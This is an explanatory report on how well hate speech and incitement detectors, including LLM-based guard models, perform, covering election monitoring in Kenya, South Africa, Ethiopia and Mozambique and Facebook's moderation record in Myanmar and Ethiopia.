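HateCheck's hand-written sentences show which kinds of post detection systems tend to misclassify. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems on HateCheck in English and its versions in ten other languages. They chose harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as quotations and negations, and hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety software. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless sentences that the system flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful ones that it missed.

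| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53 / 61 | 4 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52 / 42 | 44 / 52 | 58 / 19 |
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 41 / 15 | 43 / 50 | 23 / 72 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 26 / 9 | 29 / 63 | 20 / 77 |
| PolyGuard | 61 / 1 | 69 / 16 | 57 / 40 |

The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so these rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic. Developers built the language models Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate social media. The larger version of Qwen3Guard did better than the small one in English but missed more of the hateful sentences in Arabic and romanised Hindi. A word list that flags nothing in romanised Hindi has no false positives there, so reporting only its false positive rate would be misleading.

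Detectors can mistake posts that quote or condemn hate for hate itself. One harmless tweet in the HateDay dataset that received a high score asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". The small version of Qwen3Guard flagged about two-thirds of the sentences that quoted hate to oppose it. In a conflict, the people most likely to repeat a threat in full are often those warning others about it. A monitor who counts their posts as incitement will overestimate hostility and may report the wrong accounts.

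A program that detects incitement can mistake a news report for the real thing, because an accurate report repeats the call to violence. An invented example is the headline "Militia leader tells followers to drive settlers out of the valley". The program can give less weight to posts from known news outlets, but this fails when an outlet is itself spreading incitement, as the Rwandan radio station RTLM did, or when somebody shares a genuine report with a comment urging people to join in.

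**Reclaimed slurs.** HateCheck pairs the sentence "We fought hard for queer rights" with one that uses the same word as an insult. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four systems in the original 2021 test judged only about 18 to 40 percent of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs correctly. The systems almost always judged harmless swearing correctly, probably because it is common in training data. Zhang and colleagues found the same error in African French. Their fine-tuned classifier flagged a woman's post as abuse when she wrote that a man had taken her for a *go facile*, slang for a promiscuous woman, and that he had only hurt his own chances.

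**Sarcasm and veiled hostility.** In one Tigrinya tweet in AfriHate, a user asks whether Tigrayans have no man like Bismarck, who unified Germany. The tweet contains no insulting word, but the annotators labelled it as hate. Software can sometimes catch irony that people miss. A Bengali comment adapts the proverb about digging a canal and letting in a crocodile, replacing the crocodile with Rohingya refugees. Khondoker and colleagues' classifier scored it 0.94 for hostility to an ethnic group, although the annotators had marked it as non-violent, a label the team judged to be a mistake. But the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard missed between 40 and 62 percent of the veiled hostility towards women that Zhang and colleagues collected, depending on the language.

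The common Hausa greeting meaning "how are you" contains a word spelled like an English slur for Jews. The classifier trained on American posts gave tweets with this greeting very high scores for hate, while the one trained on Nigerian tweets did not. Mixing languages (code-mixing) can also hide hostility, because a program may process the English half of a sentence and miss an insult in Yoruba. The results for romanised Hindi show that changing the alphabet alone can have a similar effect.

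**New coded terms.** About 94 percent of the hateful tweets in the random Nigerian sample contained none of the 134 keywords that the team had compiled from lexicons, dictionaries and lists of targeted groups. A project that used those keywords to collect posts would have missed nearly all the hateful ones before running any classifier. Research datasets also go out of date. AfriHate's tweets end in 2023, so a high score on them cannot show whether software would recognise a code word that people began to use in 2026.

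To depend less on keywords, Tonneau and colleagues had a classifier score 100 million Nigerian tweets and asked annotators to label 100 drawn from the top tenth. They retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process 25 times. Nearly three-quarters of the hateful tweets they found this way contained none of the keywords, and classifiers trained on them did better on the random sample. A monitoring project could do the same each week to keep up with new terms, provided people also read some low-scoring posts.

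## Monitoring projects during elections and crises

Accuracy tests cover only the labelling of posts. Monitoring projects also have to send posts to someone who can act on them, and most of what these projects publish is about that later stage.

### Kenya's 2022 election

Two UN agencies, UNDP and OHCHR, ran a project from January 2022 to April 2023 to counter incitement around Kenya's general election of August 2022. The UN Peacebuilding Fund provided $1 million and the German government a little over half a million. The agencies' Kenyan partner was the National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC), the state body to which Umati had passed some of its posts. The agencies hired a consortium called MAPEMA, Kiswahili for "early". Code for Africa (CfA) searched for posts, the youth media company Shujaaz made comics and videos, and the marketing firm AIfluence recruited people with small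 online followings to spread messages.

*Online Election Monitoring in Kenya*, a set of slides by CfA, describes two ways it found posts. CfA merged the commission's list of hateful terms with its own and added new ones, for a total of 169 words and phrases. It also drew up a watchlist of 15,980 candidates and others involved in the election. When a post from a listed account went viral, analysts received an alert by email or office chat and read the post. The watchlist was a simple way to take the speaker's influence into account, which a word list cannot do.

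CfA could follow only some of the people on its watchlist. It reports that 6,199 of them, or 39 percent, were on social media: 4,613 on Facebook, 1,146 on Twitter, 420 on Instagram and 20 on TikTok. These four numbers add up to exactly 6,199. Since many politicians use both Facebook and Twitter, CfA probably counted accounts rather than people. If so, it could follow fewer than 39 percent of the people on the list.

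CfA counted 893 cases of hate speech and incitement between 31 May and 20 October, about six a day. Most were on Facebook and Twitter, and the number was highest just before and after the vote. UNDP's *PBF Project Progress Report* (2023), the project's final report, gives 947 cases by September, but 240 of those were false information. Neither document gives the number of flagged posts that analysts rejected, so nobody can calculate the method's precision. Neither lists the languages the searches covered.

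The consortium wrote 20 reports between May and October, and the project shared its findings with a government task force on the election, peace groups and the social media companies. It forwarded 126 cases to what UNDP calls relevant organisations. CfA also held 11 training sessions for NCIC staff and spent 16 days in the commission's offices. The project gave the commission phones for monitoring WhatsApp groups, which extended a state body's monitoring beyond public posts. The commission separately flagged 45 possible cases of incitement or hate speech between 12 and 14 August, when Kenyans were waiting for the presidential result.

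*Transformer Based Kenyan Election Misinformation and Hatespeech monitoring* describes a Twitter dashboard that a separate group built for the same election. It combined a classifier for hate speech, another for the mood of posts about each candidate, a detector of automated accounts and a program to identify the language, and it could produce hourly and daily reports. The developers ran out of time before the vote and could not afford to run it live, so they published the code instead. A dashboard also needs staff to read its reports and contacts who will respond to them, and the UN project spent much of its budget on such people.

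### Real411, a complaints system

South Africa's main system relies on the public to find the posts. Media Monitoring Africa, a non-profit now called Moxii Africa, runs Real411 with the national editors' forum, the Press Council and an online advertising trade body. Anyone can submit a post they think is disinformation, harassment, hate speech or incitement to violence. A committee checks whether the complaint falls within its scope, and a sub-committee decides what to do. According to SAnews' *LGE 2026* (2026), it can refer a case to the electoral commission, the police, the Human Rights Commission, the Press Ombud or the Electoral Court. The complainant learns the outcome and can appeal.

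Unlike a word match, a complaint comes from a reader who understood the post and was alarmed by it. People can also report WhatsApp messages, which no outside program can search. But the committee sees only what people choose to report, and they tend to report their opponents, as rival groups in Ethiopia did. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how much incitement there is or whether it is increasing.

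Real411 defines incitement strictly: a post must meet all the criteria, which come from South African criminal law, including the Cybercrimes Act and the Riotous Assemblies Act. In 2020 the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change, then at the University of Cape Town, asked Real411 to assess a series of tweets with the anti-immigrant hashtag #putsouthafricansfirst. Daily Maverick's *#putsouthafricansfirst* (2020) reported that the results showed some accounts breaking the law with impunity, and Real411 had no power to punish them.

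### A tracker for posts that stop just short

In July 2021, about 300 people died in riots and looting in South Africa after former president Jacob Zuma was jailed. The Human Rights Commission later found that inflammatory posts had stoked fear and anger and mobilised people. Media Monitoring Africa responded with an AI tool, Insights into Incitement. It analyses social media posts, news articles, political party statements and public complaints, and ranks each text by how likely it is to incite violence, according to ADF's *South African AI project designed to detect language that could inspire violence* (2024). Anyone can search the results on a dashboard.

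William Bird and Thandi Smith of Media Monitoring Africa explained the tool's purpose in *Real411 develops new tool to track incitement on social media* (2024), published in Daily Maverick just before that year's national election. They had noticed that people who wanted to cause trouble knew how far they could go before a platform removed their posts. The tool therefore looks for clear incitement and for posts that meet only some of the criteria. Posts of the second kind are closer to what Benesch calls dangerous speech, and a complaints committee applying the law would have to reject complaints about them.

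Bird and Smith hoped that the tool would act as an early warning system and identify new phrases and networks. In 2024 it was still a test version, and they gave no error rate for it. Ranking posts that come close to calling for violence is harder than finding plain calls to violence, because the useful examples are the ones that people disagree about. Publishing the results lets journalists and researchers check them, but it also lets people who write such posts learn which wording gets a high score.

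### The 2026 local elections

Two months before South Africa's local council elections on 4 November 2026, the Electoral Commission published a code of conduct on disinformation and named Real411 as the place to report breaches. The code requires parties and candidates to retract false information within 36 hours of learning of it, label AI-generated material, and report online disinformation to Real411 within 36 hours, according to ITWeb's *IEC gazettes code to tackle election disinformation* (2026). A draft of the code also barred parties from publishing material that might lead to public violence.

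Real411 received 184 complaints between 31 July and 31 August, 60 percent of them about the elections, according to Moxii Africa's *Electoral stakeholders target online disinformation ahead of local government elections*. Patel (2026) reported in *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints, enlists Google, Meta and TikTok* that the total had passed 700 by 20 October. Common subjects included fake advertisements for jobs at the electoral commission and unproven accusations of corruption. Election complaints went to the commission's Directorate for Electoral Offences, which made its own assessment.

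It is unclear how many of these complaints concerned violence. ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026), written the day after the vote, mentions 34 complaints about disinformation, incitement, hate speech and harassment combined, but does not give the period they covered. X accounted for 20 of them, TikTok for eight, and Facebook and WhatsApp for three each. In October the commission had renewed an agreement that was meant to give it direct access to Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, but X was not included.

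The Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change searched for posts itself and recorded more than 15,310 mentions of the elections. It judged 79 of them potentially harmful, about one in 194, according to allAfrica's *Rigging Claims, Xenophobia Fuel Tensions as South Africa Votes* (2026). Some called on people to gather at voting stations to stop foreigners from voting. Posts like these name a place and a day, so the police or a local mediator would know where to go.

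### Threats of violence in South Africa, Ethiopia and Mozambique

South African monitors had faced a more urgent situation four months before the vote. Anti-immigration campaigners had set 30 June 2026 as an unofficial deadline for undocumented immigrants to leave the country, and promoted it online and in the streets. According to Allen (2026), in *Lucrative online influence detected during South Africa's 30 June protests*, Bird said late that day that he was seeing posts about "weapons, matches, petrol, tyres", which could be read as a call to attack foreigners. Those are ordinary words, and a word list that included "matches" would also flag posts about football, but since the 1980s mobs in South Africa have killed people by setting fire to petrol-soaked tyres around their necks.

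The government's communications department said it had asked the platforms whether they knew of incitement in their feeds and what they were doing about it. The Institute for Security Studies (ISS) could not establish what came of this, and reported that there seemed to have been only a handful of takedown requests. Two campaign groups asked Facebook and X how they stop accounts from earning money from anti-immigrant hate speech. One of the groups said it had received no reply.

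CfA monitored Ethiopia's election in June 2026, less than four years after the war in Tigray ended. Its dashboard flagged 32,496 posts in three months. This figure is not comparable with the 893 cases from Kenya, because it counts posts that contained a listed word, whereas the Kenyan figure counts posts that CfA's analysts had identified as hate speech or incitement.

UNDP has introduced eMonitor+ in Mozambique, where protests after the disputed election of October 2024 turned deadly. This is UNDP's first use of the tool in sub-Saharan Africa. The software searches for hate speech, false information and online abuse of women, and UNDP intends the results for journalists, electoral bodies, human rights commissions and civil society. It is unclear whether anyone has acted on its warnings. UN peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali also asked CfA for advice after its work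 in Kenya. Unlike most monitors, peacekeepers can send patrols, but the mission in Mali closed at the end of 2023.

### Asking a platform to remove a post

Access to the platforms improved in Kenya during the project. UN staff, the commission and civil society groups held four meetings with companies including Meta, TikTok and Twitter. Twitter gave the project's partners a faster way to report posts, and some inciting videos were removed. The total number of removals is uncertain. According to the summary of the project's evaluation, *End Term Evaluation Report for the Project on Enhancing Early Warning* (Kabongah, 2023), more than 800 cases were eventually taken down, but UNDP and the commission's chief executive say only that the companies removed some of the cases.

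How quickly posts are removed matters as much as how many are removed, since a post may do its harm within a day. In August 2024 Bird told Emmett (2024) that a reported threat of violence can be removed within hours, whereas the courts take weeks or months. Monitors could check how often this happens by recording when they reported each post, when it disappeared and how many people had seen it by then, but the Kenyan final report does not include these times.

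Removal also depends on the company's willingness to act, as the handful of requests and the unanswered questions of June 2026 suggest. Even prompt removal may not prevent violence, because copies circulate and the anger behind the post remains. The German study of the Network Enforcement Act still comes closest to showing that removing posts reduces attacks, and companies risked fines under that law.

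### Warning local mediators

Warning people on the spot can work even when the post stays up. In Kenya, the Uwiano Platform for Peace, a network of state bodies and civil society groups, collected reports from text messages, county monitors and the online searches. It passed them to mediators, peace committees and the police, who might arrange a meeting between communities, increase patrols or broadcast an appeal for calm.

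The project set a target of dealing with 90 percent of reported incidents. Its documents disagree about how close it came.

| Source of the figure | Incidents reported | Dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| UNDP: Uwiano in the 2017 election | 94 | 70% |
| UNDP: Uwiano, July to September 2022 | 215 | 164 (76%) |
| UNDP: Uwiano, project total | over 400 | 80% |
| Kabongah, main text: Uwiano | over 200 | 70% |
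| Kabongah, summary: whole project | not given | over 90% |
| UNDP: WhatsApp group, weeks before and after the vote | 114 | 77 (68%) |
| UNDP: centre in Isiolo county | 25 | 23 (92%) |

By the lowest Uwiano figure, the network did no better than in 2017, although it may have handled more reports. Only the small Isiolo centre has figures that support a share above 90 percent. "Dealt with" covers everything from a patrol to a radio message, and does not mean that an attack was imminent or that the response stopped it.

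The accounts from individual counties are more informative. In Isiolo, where communities quarrel over land, water and pasture, residents met neighbours from Garissa for the first time in two years. Women whom the project had trained as mediators in Wajir worked on old disputes in two constituencies before the vote. Such meetings address a conflict directly and would be worth holding even if nobody had posted anything, so they are weak evidence of the value of the online monitoring. UNDP's report does not link any of them to a flagged post.

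### Answering a post with another message

A counter-message leaves the original in place and tries to change how people interpret it. PesaCheck, CfA's fact-checking service, published 301 checks of claims about the election. UNDP reports that these led Facebook to label more than 550,000 posts. That is about 1,800 labels for each check, presumably because Facebook applied one verdict to many copies of the same claim. This is the project's clearest case of a small team's work having a large effect on what users saw. But the checks dealt with false claims, only some of which were hateful, and the number of labels does not measure what readers did after seeing one.

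The project also paid for messages of its own. Fourteen local-language radio stations reached an estimated 10.4 million listeners, and AIfluence's 200 recruits reached 8.5 million social media users, of whom 459,000 liked, shared or replied to a message. National television and radio campaigns are credited with 41.8 million listeners, but that total must count many people more than once, because the country has roughly 50 million people, including small children.

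The better evidence on whether campaigns against incitement persuade people comes from Kenya's earlier elections. Courtroom comedy episodes tested around 2013 made viewers more aware that politicians use incitement for their own advantage. No comparable experiment tested the far larger 2022 campaign.

### Referring a post to the police

The commission and the public prosecutor were investigating 60 cases from the 2022 project at the time of the final report. The project had promised to report the numbers of incidents, investigations and prosecutions. The 2017 baseline was 106 reported cases and 12 prosecutions. For 2022, UNDP gives the numbers of incidents and investigations but not of prosecutions. Showing that referral deters incitement would require the number of prosecutions, because speakers who are investigated but not prosecuted may conclude that they will not be punished.

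Deterrence could also work without a trial. One person interviewed in Nairobi told Kabongah that the commission's monitoring and public naming of politicians had made it harder for them to organise violence. This is plausible, because politicians have reputations to lose and a watchlist keeps them under scrutiny, but it is one person's opinion.

Police investigations and arrests reported in South Africa are not evidence that monitors found incitement and the police stopped it. Police were investigating about 14 cases linked to the 2026 vote, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), but these involved stolen ballot papers, intimidation and fights between party members. A government spokesman said that police had also arrested people for misinformation, but his example of illegal conduct was sharing a photograph of one's own marked ballot.

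### Counting activity

UNDP's final report rates the Kenyan project "on track with significant peacebuilding results". One of the two measures behind this rating was the "reduction or containment" of violence after Uwiano or a partner had intervened. The project measured this by the share of alerts that somebody had dealt with. That share reflects activity rather than results, and a project can raise it by replying to more messages even if violence does not fall. According to the report, the project had not collected data on its outcomes.

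Even the activity counts need careful reading. The evaluation lists a target of ten monthly early-warning reports as exceeded, although the project had produced five. The evaluator seems to have also counted the public opinion surveys that Amnesty International ran in seven counties.

Kabongah interviewed staff, officials and partner organisations, held 12 group discussions with about 120 people in six counties, and sent an online questionnaire to people who had worked for the project as influencers or researchers. About 91 percent of those who answered the questionnaire thought the project had improved coordination. Kabongah concluded that the project's theory was valid because there was a "universal perception" that the project was linked to the peaceful transfer of power. The project had paid, trained or helped most of the people who held this perception, and Kabongah acknowledges that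 they may not speak for Kenyans in general. The evaluation found out whether partners shared information and why the project started late, but an evaluation of this kind cannot establish how much violence there would have been without the project.

Other bodies have claimed credit for the same calm. NCIC's *The 2022 Kenyan Experience* says the commission "played a major role in delivering peace". In November 2023 the commission's chairman said a different project had reduced hate speech on social media and in public places, according to allAfrica. These claims may all be partly true, but the peaceful election alone does not show that any one organisation's work made a difference.

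### Why less violence is hard to show

Suppose a monitor warns that a crowd may attack a market on Friday, elders meet on Thursday, and nothing happens. The meeting may have prevented an attack, or the warning may have been a false alarm, and the monitor's records look the same in both cases. Since false alarms are much more common than real threats, a project that counts every warning followed by calm as a success will greatly overstate its effect.

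Comparing monitored counties with others does not by itself show whether monitoring reduces violence. Projects choose the most dangerous counties, which would probably have more violence than the rest even if the work helped. Comparing one election with the last is no more reliable, because candidates, courts and police change in between. Hotlines and trained observers also increase the number of incidents reported, so a successful project may appear to have made violence worse.

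It can also be unclear whether a killing was connected to speech. On 20 June 2026 someone shot dead Sinovuyo Dyokwe, a Democratic Alliance candidate in Cape Town, after a day of voter registration. She had reportedly received extortion threats, and investigators considered whether organised crime was behind the murder, according to EU SEE's *Political violence ahead of the 2026 Local Government Elections* (2026). A study of the effect of monitoring that counted every such death as election violence would include crimes that monitoring hate speech could not have prevented.

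### A design that could show it

The most convincing way to test whether mediators reduce violence would be to choose by lottery which districts get them. A project with enough money for mediators in half of the districts at risk would draw that half at random, and an independent organisation would record violence in all of them in the same way. Apart from the mediators, the two groups of districts should differ only by chance, so a large enough gap in violence would be due to the mediators. The project would have to decide in advance which incidents count and over what period.

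Withholding a warning about a planned killing would be indefensible, and the lottery does not require it. Projects could report every credible threat to life to the police in all districts and assign only the additional work by chance. If the money will eventually cover every district, a lottery can determine which ones start first, and the later ones serve as the comparison until their turn comes. A team that receives more alerts than it can follow up could also draw lots among equally urgent ones, which is arguably fairer than answering them in order of arrival.

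Violence is rare, so such a trial needs many places. The table shows how many, assuming the project halves the share of places with serious violence. The calculation uses the usual standards of a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

| Places with violence without the project | With the project | Places needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 390 |
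| 10% | 5% | about 860 |
| 4% | 2% | about 2,270 |

Kenya's 47 counties are too few for any row of the table, and its 290 constituencies are too few for the first row. Its 1,450 wards are enough for the second row, but violence would be rarer in such small areas and effects would spill over between them. Nigeria's 774 local government areas would be enough if a fifth of them would otherwise see violence. Detecting an effect smaller than a halving, which is more realistic, would require many more places. Researchers can reduce the number of places needed by using records of earlier violence to pair similar places, or by running the same trial in several countries and combining the results.

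Randomly assigning districts cannot test takedowns, because a post removed for one district disappears for all. Monitors could instead randomly choose which borderline posts to report to the platform at once and which to report a day later, then compare how many views, copies and threatening replies each group received. This would measure how far posts spread, not whether they lead to violence, but it would need hundreds of posts instead of hundreds of districts.

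If a project scores posts and responds only to those above a fixed threshold, researchers can estimate the effect of responding by comparing what followed posts just above and just below the threshold. These posts should be much alike, so a difference in what followed would probably be due to the response. Umati's scores could not have supported this comparison because they were unreliable and had only a few levels.

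Kenya and Nigeria hold general elections in 2027. Nigeria votes early in the year, which leaves almost no time to set up a trial there. Kenya is due to vote in August. The 2022 project left the commission with trained staff and a manual, and German money paid for further support until November 2023. Kabongah recommends that work on preventing election violence continue through the whole electoral cycle and intensify six months before the vote, which in Kenya would be February 2027. To test whether that work reduces violence, organisers would have to do the random assignment before it starts.

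## Investigations of the platforms in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Monitoring groups depend on the platforms both to see posts and to get them removed. Only the companies can search everything that users publish, including in private groups, so Facebook's record in Myanmar and Ethiopia is the largest test so far of finding incitement with software. Facebook's owner, called Meta since October 2021, publishes few results for individual countries. Most of what outsiders know comes from UN investigators, human rights groups, leaked documents and lawsuits, and none of these sources shows the whole system.

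### Myanmar before 2018

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began "clearance operations" in northern Rakhine State, and more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh. Facebook had been available in the country since 2011, and by 2018 about 20 million people there used it. Phone companies sold handsets with the app already installed, according to the refugees who sued in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Amnesty International later found that in mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin.

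A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission investigating the conduct of Myanmar's army reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred, and that the company's response had been "slow and ineffective". One post accused a human rights defender of betraying the country by cooperating with the mission, and commenters called for him to be killed. The investigators reported the post four times, and each time Facebook answered that it did not break the rules. The company removed it weeks later, after the investigators approached a contact there, but they then found at least 16 copies in circulation.

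Someone had already found the threat and pointed it out, and the company either disagreed or did not understand the comments, so better software would not have fixed this. One post is not enough to establish how often that happened, but it fits what Burmese users had been complaining about for years.

The mission established that hateful posts were common and easy to find, but could not determine how many people had read them or how many attackers they had influenced, because Facebook would not provide figures for the country. The investigators therefore asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence, which nobody has done with the company's data.

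Facebook commissioned its own inquiry from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit that advises companies. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, a post on the company's website, Warofka (2018) accepted BSR's conclusion that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using it to "foment division and incite offline violence". Neither Warofka nor BSR conceded that Facebook played a part in causing the violence, though campaigners sometimes report the post as an admission that it did.

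BSR carried out its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from May to September 2018, interviewing 60 people in Myanmar as well as Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. Interviews can show what users went through when they reported a threat, but not what share of threats the company missed. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a legal critique, called the assessment anodyne. The critic thought journalists had taken it for a confession partly because of how Warofka introduced it.

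### Why the share found by software is misleading

Warofka also reported what Facebook had changed. By November 2018 it had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages, about one for every 200,000 users. It had begun to remove false information that could contribute to imminent violence, which its rules had previously allowed. Software looked for graphic violence and for violent and dehumanising comments, and Facebook showed those posts to fewer people until a reviewer had checked them.

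Between July and September 2018, Facebook took action on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar for hate speech. Its software had found 63 percent of them before any user reported them, compared with 52 percent in the previous quarter and 13 percent at the end of 2017. Companies call this share the proactive rate. It excludes hateful posts that nobody found, so it does not measure recall, though the two are easily confused.

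Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts, and the company acts on 40 of them, 39 found by software and one reported by a user. Its proactive rate is 97.5 percent and its recall is 4 percent. The proactive rate can also rise when fewer people report posts. The Rohingya plaintiffs allege that the form for reporting posts was only in English, which would have kept reports in Myanmar low.

These invented figures are close to some real ones. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to US regulators and Congress. In one, employees estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of hate speech worldwide and about 0.6 percent of posts that broke its rules on violence and incitement. Facebook's published proactive rate for hate speech was then about 97 percent.

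The company replied that removals were the wrong measure, because it also limited how many people saw many bad posts. It preferred prevalence, the share of all views that go to hateful posts, which it said had fallen by almost half in nine months to about 5 views in 10,000. Prevalence better measures what users see, but the company published it as a worldwide average, which hides changes in small countries. If one view in 300 came from Ethiopia, and hateful views there tripled while nothing changed elsewhere, the worldwide figure would rise by less than 1%.

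Most people in Myanmar typed Burmese with a font called Zawgyi instead of Unicode, the international standard for storing text. The two systems use the same codes for different characters, so software trained on one cannot correctly process text typed in the other. Warofka wrote that this made automatic detection and reporting harder, and more reviewers could not solve the problem. Facebook stopped offering Zawgyi to new users and worked on converters, and Myanmar officially moved to Unicode in October 2019.

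### Ranking, and who was posting

Facebook also chose which posts to show people. In a 2022 report on the Rohingya, Amnesty argued that Facebook's ranking had spread hatred further than the people posting it could have done alone, and rejected the company's defence that malicious users had abused a neutral service. PBS News covered the report in *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022).

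The refugees who sued Meta make the same argument, which the American judges illustrated with the example of a user who publishes a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy against Buddhists. The story draws angry comments and shares. The ranking program counts these as signs of interest and shows the story to more people, who add more comments. The user notices the attention and writes another such story instead of another recipe. This can happen without anyone at the company preferring hatred, and the plaintiffs do not allege that anyone did.

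Amnesty's best evidence concerned a video of Ashin Wirathu, a monk who led much of the agitation against Muslims and whom Facebook had banned in 2018. The video was still circulating in 2020, and an internal Facebook document stated that more than 70 percent of its views had come from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests the next video to someone who has just watched another. So most viewers had not looked for it. However, the document covers only this video and dates from three years after the killings. Measuring the effect of ranking in 2017 would require comparing what users saw with what they would have seen in a chronological feed, and only Meta has the records for that.

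Investigators have also used Facebook's records to find out who ran the pages. Facebook preserved data from the accounts it removed in 2018, including the army commander's, and in 2020 began giving some of it to the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence for trials. In 2024 the mechanism's investigators reported on 43 Facebook pages, some of them apparently devoted to celebrities or news. They had counted more than 10,000 hateful posts on these pages from the second half of 2017. The pages shared administrators, and people had often posted to them from internet addresses that the army also used.

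A monitor reading these pages in 2017 would have seen fan pages and separate insults, and could not have told that the army ran them. Only Facebook could see from its login records that the pages were under shared control, and it did not act on those records until after the Rohingya had fled.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has now considered this evidence. On 19 November 2026 it found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. The Gambia, which brought the case, had argued that the army deliberately produced and spread hatred on Facebook, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), discusses a "Facebook military network" and lists hate speech among the factors relevant to inferring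 genocidal intent. Speech therefore served as evidence of the army's intent, whereas the Rwandan and German researchers had tried to measure whether it made people kill.

### Ethiopia: posts that people saw and left up

War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. An internal audit that year found that Facebook had no software to flag hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the country's two largest languages, according to a Vice News report quoted by Media Matters. Haugen told the US Congress that the company's weak moderation was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in Ethiopia, PBS News reported.

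Leaked documents like these are good evidence of what employees knew and when. They are weaker evidence of how the whole company behaved, since many are proposals or arguments between colleagues, and Haugen chose them to support a complaint. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, cites a leaked document from April 2020 on "soft actions", measures that stop short of removing a post. She reads it as showing that Facebook preferred them because removals would have lowered its score for "meaningful social interactions", its measure of how much users react to one another. The document is consistent with that motive, but soft actions also have a legitimate use, since they keep harmless posts from being removed when software flags them by mistake.

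By the middle of 2021 the company had detection software for Amharic. In November it announced that it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia since May, and that it had found 98 percent of them before anyone reported them. It also said it could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali. Like those for Myanmar, these figures do not show how much hate speech the company missed.

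One of the posts Facebook missed or left up concerned Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. In October 2021 a widely shared Facebook post revealed his Tigrayan ethnicity and accused him of ties to the TPLF. Users called him a snake and a threat to the Amhara. Some complained that the posts would only warn him and urged others to hurry. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead. His son Abrham says he had reported the posts and that Facebook told him eight days after the killing that it had removed one.

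The posts had the features that Umati's monitors looked for. Users compared a man to an animal because of his ethnicity, described him as a danger to their group and discussed acting against him. The case also connects speech to a killing more closely than any statistical study can, because the posts named the victim. But it does not settle whether they caused his death, since no court has established whether the gunmen had read them or whether someone who already wanted him dead had written them.

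Amnesty investigated this killing and others for a 2023 report on the Tigray war. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, Amnesty concluded that Meta's systems had failed to detect and deal with posts against Tigrayans while its ranking spread them. The evidence that ranking spread the posts again came from outside the ranking system, so it is weaker than the evidence that Meta failed to respond to them. A member of an Ethiopian civil society group, whom Amnesty calls Gelila, had belonged to Meta's "trusted partner" programme, which lets selected groups report posts through a separate channel. She told Amnesty that the company was "extremely slow in reacting". Gathimba reports that when another partner asked Facebook to remove dangerous posts, its staff replied that they were not "arbiters of truth".

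Two rulings by the Oversight Board describe in more detail how Meta handled individual posts internally. Meta created and funds the Board, which decides whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts.

In the first case, from July 2021, an Ethiopian user wrote in Amharic that TPLF fighters had killed and raped civilians in the Raya Kobo area with the help of Tigrayan residents. Meta's Amharic software flagged the post, and two reviewers in turn judged it to be hate speech. After the user appealed to the Board, Meta decided that the reviewers had been wrong and restored the post. In December 2021 the Board ruled that Meta had been right to remove it, but for a different reason, because an unverified rumour like this could set off violence in the middle of a war. Experts the Board consulted had told it that the press hardly covered the areas where people were fighting, so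 Ethiopians relied on Facebook for news, which makes both false rumours and the removal of true reports more harmful.

The second case concerned a post by the communications office of Tigray's regional government. In February 2022 the office called in Tigrinya for federal soldiers to turn their guns on the prime minister's side, and warned that those who refused would die. Software flagged this post as well, but two reviewers decided that it broke no rule. Specialists whom Meta had assigned to the Ethiopian crisis overruled them, and the company removed the post after two days, when it had more than 300,000 views. The Board upheld the removal in October 2022.

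In both cases the software correctly flagged the post, but trained reviewers disagreed about what to do with it. Annotators who labelled Amharic and Tigrinya tweets for research disagreed in a similar way. The two cases do not show how often the software succeeds, because posts that are neither flagged nor reported seldom reach the Board. The Board has also ruled against removal, finding in two Burmese cases in 2021 that Meta had taken down posts it should have left up.

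The Board also recommended that Meta commission an independent review of how people had used its services in Ethiopia to spread hatred and rumours. When the campaign group Global Witness ran its own tests the following year, it was still asking Meta to carry out the review.

### Advertisements calling for murder

Global Witness tested Facebook's software without the company's permission by submitting hateful texts as paid advertisements, which Facebook checks before publication. It scheduled each advertisement for a future date, waited for Facebook to approve or reject it, and then deleted it, so no user saw it. Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board* (2023) lists the results.

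| Country and content | Language | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar: real posts inciting violence against the Rohingya | Burmese | 8 | 8 |
| Ethiopia: real posts inciting violence against ethnic groups | Amharic | 12 | 12 |
| Ethiopia: second attempt, a week later | Amharic | 2 | 2 |
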